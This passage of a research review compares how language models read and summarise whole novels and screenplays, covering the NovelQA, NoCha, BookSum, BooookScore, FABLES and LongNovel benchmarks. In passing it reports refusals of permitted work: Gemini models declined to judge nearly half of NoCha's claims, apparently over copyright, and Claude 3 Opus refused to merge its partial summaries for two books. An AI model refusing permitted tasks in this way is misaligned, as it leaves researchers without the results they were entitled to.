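| Claude 2.1 | 77.65% | 54.46% | 61.96% | 30.57% |
| InternLM2 20B | 55.59% | 40.87% | 37.74% | 21.10% |
| InternLM2 7B | 51.78% | 38.17% | 37.71% | 18.23% |

Much of GPT-4's fall occurs because it never received most of the late evidence, though the researchers interpret the fall as a weakness in handling very long inputs. Of the 3,532 pieces of evidence they could locate, 888 come after the 100,000th token, and 649 of those (73%) come after the 130,000th, beyond the end of GPT-4's window.

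A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose GPT-4 did as well on late evidence that it received as on early evidence, and fell back on its closed-book accuracy of 60.94% when the evidence was missing. Its multiple-choice score after the 100,000th token would then be:

0.27 × 83.17% + 0.73 × 60.94% = 67%

Truncation would account for about 16 of the 24 points that GPT-4 lost. The estimate is rough because it treats each piece of evidence as a separate question, but it suggests that missing text caused most of the drop.

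Claude 2.1 is a better test because its window held 200,000 tokens, and only 226 of the 888 late pieces of evidence (25%) come after the 210,000th token. The same calculation, with its closed-book accuracy of 51.77%, predicts a score of 71%, but Claude 2.1 scored 54.46%. Truncation explains less than a third of its 23-point fall. The rest could come from a real difficulty with distant text, or the late questions could be harder, since a question with several pieces of evidence is more likely to have one late in the book. Wang and colleagues did not compare early and late questions of the same type.

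The NovelQA paper also tested whether multi-hop questions became harder as the greatest distance between pieces of evidence grew. Spearman's correlation between distance and accuracy, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was between −0.18 and −0.25 for the four models tested, so accuracy was somewhat lower when the evidence was further apart. Counting questions may explain some of this, since they are hard and their evidence can be anywhere in the book.

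The evidence is also concentrated early in the novels. A quarter of it is in the first tenth, where authors introduce characters and settings, and three quarters comes before the 100,000th token. A model that reads only the first half of a long novel can therefore still do fairly well on NovelQA, and perhaps on InfinityBench too.

### The leaderboard

The public leaderboard on NovelQA's official website, in a copy from March 2026, lists no model newer than Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Claude 3 Sonnet is first on open answers with 53.66%, and GPT-4 is first on multiple choice with 71.80%. Newer scores are spread across separate research papers that use different judges and selections of questions. There appear to be no scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

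Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton University submitted the third entry on the multiple-choice list, a version of GPT-4 that received retrieved passages instead of the whole novel and scored 67.89%. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses NovelQA to show how a benchmark's format can distort a comparison of costs. A model answers all the questions about a novel in one session, so the cost of reading it is spread over an average of 26 questions. In this format, retrieval cost half as much as full-context reading. It would cost less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy, for a user who asks one question at a time and pays for the whole novel each time. Providers that store a processed novel now charge much less for later questions, so the difference is probably smaller today.

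## NoCha: paired true and false claims about new novels

NoCha, short for "A Novel Challenge", tests whether a model can tell true statements about a novel from false ones. It contains 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024. Changing the names in well-known novels, as InfinityBench does, doesn't reliably disguise them. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from InfinityBench's altered novels, and it recognised the originals and identified the changed names. So for NoCha they chose mostly books too recent to appear much in the training data of the time.

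### How readers wrote the claims

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 18 freelancers and five volunteers who had already read recent novels. The books range from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens and average 127,000. These annotators wrote a true claim about an event or character, then a false one about the same thing, and explained the difference. The false claim had to contain some truth, and the guidelines discouraged swapping in a random name. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model produced one claim and the annotator wrote the other.

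Two of the researchers reviewed every pair, which took each of them about 160 hours, including correspondence with the annotators. Good pairs became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15 per book.

### A pair from *The Tainted Cup*

The NoCha website shows a pair of claims about *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery set in an invented world. Both concern Nusis, who has the skills of an "Apoth", and a "reagents key" from a wooden chest belonging to Rona. In the true claim, Nusis "is unable to reverse engineer the type of portal" that the key opens, but in the false one she uses her skills and succeeds. The annotator explains that Nusis can't work out what the object opens because it is actually the cure for a poison, not a key.

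A sentence in which Nusis admits she is baffled would not show which claim is true, because she could succeed 50 pages later. The reader has to connect the object she examines with the one from Rona's chest and follow her attempt to its end. The discovery that the key is a cure then confirms that she never found a portal. The true claim's wording is a weakness, because a very strict reader could reject it for mentioning a portal when the object opens nothing.

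In the answers that Karpinska and colleagues show, the model made a different mistake. It rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from Rona's chest. It labelled the false claim correctly without raising that objection, but its two answers contradict each other.

### Credit only for both claims

To prevent a model from earning credit this way, Karpinska and colleagues use pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model labels both claims correctly. The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time, and writes a short explanation before its label. Three simple cases show the effect of the rule:

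Guessing at random: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Always answering "true": 1 × 0 = 0%

Getting 80% of claims right, independently: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

A model that understood the events should get more pairs right than it would if its answers to the two claims were independent, because the knowledge that settles one claim also settles the other. If it labelled 80% of each kind of claim correctly, its pair accuracy could be as high as 80%. The closed models Karpinska and colleagues tested scored two to six percentage points lower than they would have if their answers were independent. GPT-4o, for example, labelled 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones correctly, which would give a pair accuracy of 59% if the answers were independent, but it scored 55.8%.

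In the published counts, GPT-4o judged 617 pairs and got both claims right in 344. It called both claims true in 134 pairs, called both false in 124, and reversed the labels in 15. Almost all its failures therefore came from giving two contradictory claims the same label.

### First results

The table gives the results from 2024. For open models tested with two prompts, it shows the better result. The highest score reported since then is 67.4%, for OpenAI's o1-preview, which led the benchmark in early 2025 according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025).

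| Model | Pairs tested | True claims right | False claims right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | – | – | 95–97% |
| GPT-4o | 617 | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
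| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Command R (open) | 445 | 74.4% | 44.3% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ (open) | 445 | 58.7% | 49.2% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (open) | 331 | 69.5% | 32.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-10M (open) | 1,001 | 77.5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| LongLLaMA (open) | 937 | 63.8% | 19.7% | 4.9% |

Karpinska and colleagues did not truncate books, so each model judged only claims about books that fitted its context window. The two Gemini models also refused to judge nearly half the claims, probably because of copyright. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models judged, their ranking did not change.

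Every open model scored below chance. Gemma-10M came close to always answering "true", getting most of the true claims right and most of the false ones wrong. Some open models also produced no label, which counts as a failure.

To measure human performance, the team hired one new reader for each of six books. These readers gave the expected label to 148 of 152 individual claims, or 97.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy on individual claims was 76.7%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the readers' four disagreements affected two pairs or four, so human accuracy on pairs was either 97% or 95%. In one of the disagreements, the original annotator was wrong, having confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film of it.

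### One sentence or the whole book

Annotators also judged how much text a reader needs for 121 of the pairs. They found that 12.4% need only one or two sentences, 39.7% need a passage of up to about four paragraphs, and 47.9% need evidence scattered through the book. The table compares whole-book reading with a version of GPT-4o that received only the 50 best-matching excerpts from a search program, on average 17% of the book.

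| Evidence needed | Six closed models, whole book | GPT-4o, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| One passage | 47.6% | 64.7% | 45.8% |
| Scattered | 41.6% | 47.7% | 41.4% |

Pairs with scattered evidence were the hardest overall, but the 18-point difference between the top and bottom rows is uncertain. Only 15 pairs needed just a sentence or two of evidence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 12 of its 13 right. Without that model, the average for the top row falls to 54% and the difference to 12 points. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on both rows. Even the easiest pairs were far harder than a needle-in-a-haystack test, on which GPT-4 Turbo gets a perfect score at 128,000 tokens.

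Over all 1,001 pairs, GPT-4o with 50 excerpts scored 49.7%, about the same as Claude 3 Opus with whole books. With five excerpts it scored 28.2%, labelling 90.0% of false claims correctly but only 33.7% of true ones. It evidently tended to answer "false" when the excerpts lacked the evidence. If claims had been scored individually instead of in pairs, it would have scored 62%.

Karpinska and colleagues also tested the effect of surrounding text, using the four books that are collections of stories or essays. Models judged the same claims with the whole collection and with only the relevant piece, which averaged about 8,500 tokens. Claude 3 Opus got 44 of 69 pairs right with the single piece and 26 with the collection. On the 25 pairs that every model judged under both conditions, GPT-4o got 18 right with the single piece and 12 with the collection, while Gemini 1.5 Flash got 12 both times.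 Unrelated text made the task much harder for some models, but models still made many mistakes when given only the relevant piece. Across all the books, longer ones were not clearly more difficult.

### Invented worlds were harder

The six closed models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, which the researchers define as realistic stories set before the Second World War. They averaged 46.8% on realistic stories set later and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world, but the rules of an invented world appear only in the book.

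Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the contemporary books were the shortest on average but not the easiest. Prior knowledge of particular novels might explain some of it. The historical group has only 67 pairs and includes *The Great Gatsby*, on which GPT-4o got 11 of 15 right. But NoCha's four classics were not easier in general, as the closed models together got 42% of the pairs about them right, against 45% for the recent books. The comparison also can't rule out that some kinds of book lend themselves to harder claims.

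### Right labels, wrong explanations

Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for 293 correctly labelled claims about books the researchers knew. They found errors in 95 of the explanations, almost a third. The error rate was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In one false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, Owen is Trey's cousin. In the novel, he is the cousin of Sonya, the main character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the claim false, but its explanation repeated this error and wrongly gave a different reason, that Owen was not really trying to solve the novel's mystery. It would probably reject the true version for the same reason, so it would get no credit under pair scoring.

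Pair scoring can also miss errors in a model's explanations. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, but supported its answer with a quotation that included a sentence not in the book. The researchers counted errors by claim, so the figures do not show how often a model earned credit for a pair despite a faulty explanation.

### The extension and the leaderboard

NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, bringing the total to 1,165 pairs from 80 books. The team tested the new pairs only on models that had beaten chance on the original ones, and only on the latest version from each family. Karpinska and colleagues had planned to use their best annotators for later additions and to put more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text. The new pairs may therefore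 be harder, so a score that includes them is not fully comparable with one from the original set.

Scores on NoCha still varied widely in February 2025, when o1-preview led with 67.4%. Pham and colleagues give 40.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 16.5% and 24.1% for three small open models. They then trained small models on 16,000 claims that language models had written from chapter outlines of public-domain books. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, and from 27.9% to 76.0% on a test made of the same kind of machine-written claims. NoCha's annotators, by contrast, could use details that an outline would leave out. The 44-point gap between the two scores after training suggests that machine-written claims are a poor substitute for claims by human readers.

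No paper appears to report full NoCha scores for the leading models of late 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the benchmark still distinguishes between them. They would probably beat o1-preview, since *SagaScale* (2026) reports 79.6% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different test that uses whole novels. If several models now score above 95%, the differences between them could be no larger than the effect of label errors.

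### The cost of private data

The team keeps the recent books and their claims private because the books are under copyright and developers could train on the claims. It has released only the 63 pairs about the four classics: *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *The Great Gatsby*.

Outsiders can run their own tests on this sample, but it is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues tested their retrieval systems on it in December 2025. Their best, a trained 14-billion-parameter model, scored 55.56% with three retrieved passages, 49.21% with five and 53.97% with ten. These scores correspond to 35, 31 and 34 correct out of 63 pairs. The standard error is about six points, so the differences mean little. The sample also covers only famous old books, which NoCha was meant to avoid. Li and colleagues trained the model partly on Pham and colleagues' claims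 about public-domain books, which may include some of the four classics.

Developers depend on the NoCha team for a score on the full benchmark. Marzena Karpinska ran the tests for Pham and colleagues, a group that included Mohit Iyyer, who also worked on NoCha. The model has to process the book again for every claim, so testing Claude 3 Opus alone cost about $3,350 in 2024, and the project asks developers to contribute credits. Outsiders also can't check the private pairs for mistakes like the one about *The Great Gatsby*. The high agreement on 76 rechecked pairs is reassuring, but the team chose the readers and ran the check itself. Independent readers could check a larger sample without the team having to publish it.

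Keeping the claims and their labels secret was reasonable in 2024, when the novels were new, but testing a commercial model still reveals the claims, though not the labels, to its provider. Secrecy also doesn't protect the novels, which, like LooGLE's documents, have had years to enter training data, so NoCha needs new novels as well as secrecy.

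## BookSum, BooookScore and FABLES: judging summaries of whole books

A model that summarises a novel can make false claims by accident, not deliberately as NoCha's annotators did, so its summary needs to be checked. BookSum (2021) compares the model's summary with one written by a person. BooookScore (2023) measures how many sentences in a summary would confuse a reader, and FABLES (2024) has people who know the book check every claim in the summary.

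The question of where Ilse hid the key has one right answer, so a marker can check a model's answer against the reference without having read *The Harbour Clock*. Summaries are harder to mark because a novel can have many good ones, and a reference summary leaves out most of the book. If a model writes that Ilse once quarrelled with the harbour master and the reference doesn't mention it, only someone who knows the novel can tell whether the claim is true.

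### BookSum and the limits of ROUGE

*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) pairs novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg with summaries from study-guide websites. The texts come in three lengths, so that researchers could start with ones short enough for the models of the time.

| Level | Examples | Average source (tokens) | Average summary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 146,532 | 160 | 41 |
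| Chapter | 12,630 | 5,102 | 505 |
| Whole book | 405 | 112,885 | 1,167 |

The websites had no summaries of single paragraphs, so a program matched each sentence of a chapter summary with the paragraph it most resembled. The whole collection covers 217 titles, some with several summaries from different websites.

The important words in BookSum's reference summaries come about equally from all four quarters of the source, whereas those in summaries of news articles and research papers come mostly from the first quarter. So a model can't do well on BookSum by rephrasing an introduction, as GPT-4 could with LooGLE's research papers.

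No model in the study could process a whole book at once, so each one summarised every paragraph separately, and the team joined the summaries with the highest model confidence. The best model, T5, scored 39.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which is the word-overlap F1 between a generated summary and a reference summary. A program that only copied sentences from the book scored 38.8, even though sentences taken from all over a novel make a poor summary.

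Kryściński and colleagues also found that summaries of the same book from different websites had much the same content in different words. Because ROUGE rewards shared wording, they call it inadequate for this kind of summary. They asked people to rate the models' summaries too, but only for fluency and coherence at the chapter and book levels. Checking a summary's accuracy would have required reading the source, which would have taken too long.

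Film scripts have the same problem. *MovieSum* (Saxena and Keller, 2024) pairs 2,200 scripts, averaging 29,000 words, with Wikipedia plot summaries averaging 717 words. *S^2tory* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer result on the same scripts, using a program that looks for the events needed to make sense of a character's development and a small model that writes the summary from those events alone. ROUGE-2 in the table counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a generated summary shares with the reference summary.

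| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first 512 tokens of the script | 10.4 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| Copy the first 1,024 tokens | 17.9 | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| Vicuna 13B, a general model | 16.4 | 3.6 | 15.4 |
| TextRank, which copies central sentences | 33.3 | 5.3 | 32.1 |
| LED, a model trained on MovieSum | 44.9 | 9.8 | 43.1 |
| LED, trained on the dialogue only | 44.7 | 10.0 | 42.9 |
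| Lu and colleagues (2026) | 46.0 | 7.9 | 42.5 |

Copying the opening pages of a script beat Vicuna on two of the three measures, and copying twice as much text raised every score. Removing all the scene descriptions barely changed LED's scores. Either LED was not using the descriptions, as Saxena and Keller suggest, or ROUGE could not detect what the summaries lost without them. The 2026 method scores highest on single-word overlap but trails LED on the other two measures. Lu and colleagues had doctoral students rate the events it selected, but did not have them judge whether the finished summaries were accurate.

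BookSum's fame has also become a weakness. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the first few words of several BookSum reference summaries, and it completed them from memory. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics with and without the text. Model judges usually found the summaries based on the text more complete, but they mostly preferred the ones from memory for *Ulysses*, and they preferred Gemini's summaries from memory for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished, which partly explains that result. The judges compared only completeness and did not see the book, so invented details could have counted in a summary's favour.

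### Two ways to summarise a book longer than the window

GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens in Chang and colleagues' study, so they had to divide each book into chunks. They compared two ways of turning the chunks into one summary. Take *The Harbour Clock*, with 134,000 tokens, and chunks of 4,096 tokens:

134,000 / 4,096 = 32.7, or 33 chunks

**Hierarchical merging** summarises the chunks separately and then summarises the summaries:

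1. The model summarises each of the 33 chunks in about 500 tokens.
2. It merges these summaries in three groups of 11. Each group has about 5,500 tokens, which leaves room for the instructions and a 900-token result.
3. It merges the three results into the final summary.

This takes 33 + 3 + 1 = 37 requests to the model. The model may summarise chapter 2 without knowing that the brass key will matter. If it leaves out the kitchen clock, no later step can put it back, and the final summary may include somebody opening the harbour gate with a brass key but not where the key came from.

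**Incremental updating** keeps one running summary. The model summarises the first chunk, then receives that summary with the second chunk and revises it, and so on to the end of the book. Whenever the summary exceeds its maximum length, the model has to compress it. Parts of the running summary might develop like this:

- After chapter 2: "Ilse hides a brass key in the kitchen clock."
- After chapter 9: "Ilse hides a brass key in the kitchen clock and an iron key in the stove."
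- After chapter 31: "During a storm, somebody opens the harbour gate with the key from the clock."

The model can connect the gate with the clock because it has the running summary when it reads chapter 31. But if an earlier compression had shortened the second version to "Ilse hides two keys in the kitchen", the model would miss the connection. Updating is also harder, since the model has to decide after every chunk what to add, what to cut and whether to rearrange the rest.

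Hierarchical merging goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 on people's example summaries and their choices between pairs of summaries. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. Chang and colleagues used written instructions instead of extra training. A million-token window makes both methods unnecessary for most novels, but researchers still develop them. For example, *NexusSum* (2025) tests a hierarchical method with several model agents on BookSum and MovieSum.

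### BooookScore: finding the confusing sentences

Chang and colleagues measured coherence, meaning whether a summary makes sense to someone who has only the summary. They bought 100 books published within the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 summarise each one by incremental updating and by hierarchical merging. Four experienced proofreaders marked every confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised. They marked 840 passages in the incremental summaries and 353 in the hierarchical ones. The researchers sorted these passages into eight types.

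| Error type | What is wrong | A proofreader's question or objection | Per 100 sentences, updating | Per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without explanation | "Who is this mysterious man?" | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | "What happened to Caeli?" | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | Why would Callista know about the investigation? | 2.8 | 1.2 |
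| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | "Why the shift to Thea's perspective?" | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | Why repeat that the school roof needs replacing? | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the plot | Why does a chase on the pier matter? | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | How can Malcolm marry Cynthia if she is his mother? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
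| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty | Why "despite her love" if love is the reason she is heartbroken? | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Omissions were the most common errors with both methods. Many occur when something from an early chunk reappears in the summary after its explanation has been dropped.

To avoid paying proofreaders for every new model, the team had GPT-4 do the same job. It receives definitions of the eight types, two annotated example summaries, the whole summary under test and one of its sentences. It either replies that there is no confusion or names the error type and asks a question. The program repeats this for every sentence and calculates:

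BooookScore = 100 × sentences without an error / all sentences

If GPT-4 finds errors in 5 out of 40 sentences, the score is 100 × 35/40 = 87.5. A sentence with two errors counts once, and a missing motive lowers the score as much as a misspelling.

To test these judgments, the proofreaders looked at marked passages from books they had not worked on. They agreed that there was a real problem in 78.2% of the passages GPT-4 had marked and 79.7% of those their fellow proofreaders had marked. The overall scores were close too. Incremental updating scored 82.1 based on the proofreaders' marks and 82.4 based on GPT-4's, and hierarchical merging scored 89.4 and 90.8. This is good evidence that GPT-4's objections are about as reasonable as a person's. But the check covers only marked errors, so it doesn't show how many GPT-4 missed.

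| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (open) | 2,048 | 72.4 | – |

With small chunks, merging produced more coherent summaries than updating for every model that could do both. An average book has 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so updating revises the running summary 92 times. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, there are two revisions, and Claude 2's score for updating rose by 12 points. Llama 2 could not do the updating and copied text from the book instead.

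Readers wanted detail as well as coherence. When the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4's summaries, they preferred the level of detail in the updated summary in 83% of cases and in the merged one in 11%. Overall, they preferred merging by only 54% to 44%.

### Why a coherent summary can be false

GPT-4 calculates a BooookScore without seeing the book, and the proofreaders had not read the books either. A false sentence can therefore pass if it is clear and raises no questions. For example, "Ilse hides the key in the stove, and her brother uses it to open the harbour gate" would pass even if, in the book, the key was in the clock and Ilse had no brother.

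Chang and colleagues found such errors in summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of the character Hari. GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, a contradiction that a coherence check could catch. When given the book in large chunks, Claude 2 also left out the whole story of the first generation, which someone reading only the summary wouldn't notice.

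A summary can even be about a different work. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had to summarise Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* from memory. It gave the plot of the television series instead, although its instructions ruled out adaptations.

### FABLES: readers check the claims one by one

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness directly. They recruited 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024, and bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, which average 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, each understandable without the rest of the summary. The researchers checked 100 of the claims against the summaries and found that GPT-4 had not added or distorted anything.

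For each book, one reader checked all five summaries in about 11 hours, using a searchable copy of the text. The reader labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason and quoted evidence from the book where possible. Some true claims had no obvious quotation to support them. One of the readers could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true, but had trouble finding a passage that proved it.

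Checking claims separately can also catch errors that a single verdict on a whole summary misses. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of short summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but in two of the collections the labels clearly followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the worst sentence. The researchers then examined 78 sentences that five model judges had all rejected in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

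| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus could read most of the books whole, which may have helped. But GPT-4 Turbo's large chunks gave it no advantage over GPT-4, so chunk size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Opus figures cover only 24 books because it refused to merge its partial summaries of the other two.

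Even 90.9% leaves few summaries free of errors. An Opus summary contained about 23 claims. If each had an independent 90.9% chance of being faithful, the chance that all of them were would be:

0.909²³ = 11%

Only five of the 130 summaries, counting all the models, received a faithful label for every claim.

### What the models got wrong and left out

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. The largest group, 38.6%, misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship. One summary said a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, when the father had bribed people to get him his dream job. Another 31.5% were about events. One summary had a mother confront the woman who had sold her daughter's manuscript. This never happens, but no single passage disproves it, so a checker has to know the whole book to rule it out. The text directly contradicted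 36.8% of the claims, while for half of them readers had to reason indirectly from the text to show the error.

The readers also commented on each summary as a whole. They criticised 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for leaving out important information, and between 65% and 85% of the other models'. Key events were the most common omission, and each model left them out of between a third and two thirds of its summaries. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left a crucial character out of 23% of theirs. Every model also got the order of events wrong in some summaries, from 33% for Opus to 62% for Mixtral.

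At least a fifth of Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude 2 had the same weakness in the BooookScore study when it was given large chunks of text. Some models also mixed up characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedications, which the researchers had left in the files.

### Automatic checkers and the false claims

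Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the readers. They used 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims about seven shorter books, and left out claims with the other two labels. They gave the model one claim at a time, with different kinds of evidence. The table gives separate F1 scores for recognising faithful and unfaithful claims.

| Checker and evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
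|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by the readers | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The high scores on faithful claims are weak evidence of skill, because a checker that accepted every claim without reading anything would get 0.95. For the unfaithful claims, precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the checker rejects. A checker that rejected 40 of the 69 false claims, along with 29 true ones, would have a precision and recall of 40/69, giving an F1 of 0.58, the same as Claude 3 Opus. It would miss 29 false claims, and about 42% of the claims it rejected would be true.

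The readers' quotations helped less than the whole book, probably because short quotations don't make sense without their context. Retrieval was no better at exposing false claims, and it is hard to search for evidence that something never happened. Opus had the most trouble telling characters apart and judging claims that required common sense or concerned matters outside the story, such as the book's structure.

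### Faithfulness and model judges in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to make summaries easier to check by comparing them with small parts of a book. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, divided 16 recent novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the key facts in each chunk at three levels, from the central theme to fine details, and wrote questions about them. The tested model received the whole novel and answered each question with a short summary, which GPT-4o compared only with the relevant chunk. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of three graduate students more than 90% of the time. The eight models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worst on fine details.

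This makes a reliable check practical, but the task is easier than the one in FABLES. Each question is about a single chunk, so the test hardly covers claims that depend on events hundreds of pages apart. A true statement from another chapter might also look unsupported when the judge has only one chunk.

*LongNovel* (2026) tests judges on longer stretches of text, using 29 Chinese novels and English chapters from BookSum. A judge receives a summary with 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of the story and has to decide whether the summary contains serious errors. Half of the 600 test summaries do, with some errors made by language models and others planted in summaries based on human-written ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries accepted and the share of bad ones rejected, for which guessing would score 50%.

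| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

*LongNovel* reports that judges get worse as the text gets longer, but the best judge did not. The scores at the longest setting are based on only 100 summaries, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs from 75% to 90%. Qwen3-8B's improvement after training may not carry over to errors that models make on their own, because its training data contained the same kinds of planted error as the test. Pham and colleagues' small model improved by a similar amount on machine-written claims but by much less on NoCha.

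Judges often rejected good summaries because of a paraphrase or a missing minor detail. Some "corrected" a sentence by repeating it word for word. Dividing a summary into pieces and rejecting it if any piece fails can make false alarms more common. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of accurate pieces, an accurate summary of 20 pieces has a 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of passing. With this method, the older DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 50% at 100,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 stayed at about 75%.

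*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether newer models write faithful summaries. It compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models with human writers on five collections of texts, including one of very long documents. Human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher for coherence. The models also judged summaries other than their own, and they too preferred the human ones.

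These are averages over several kinds of text, so they don't give the share of false claims in a book summary. No one appears to have repeated the FABLES readers' check on the leading models of 2026. Those models may well do better than Claude 3 Opus's 90.9%, but the published results don't show by how much.

Model judges can't yet settle the question on their own, because as errors become rarer, a larger share of the summaries they reject are good ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 summaries contain a serious error, and a judge is right about 83% of the good summaries and 83% of the bad ones, which is roughly DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 100,000 tokens. It would reject about 8 of the 10 bad summaries and 15 of the 90 good ones. Someone who knew the book would still have to check all 23 to find the 8 bad ones, and wouldn't see the 2 that the judge had missed.

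## STAGE: following characters through a full screenplay

*STAGE* (2026) tests whether models can work out what is true of a character, and what that character knows, at a chosen point in a film script. A summary covers the finished story, but viewers and characters partway through understand it differently. The benchmark uses 151 screenplays, 109 in English and 42 in Chinese, which average 151 scenes and about 30,000 words, or 40,000 tokens. That is about 4% of a million-token context window, so length is not the main difficulty.

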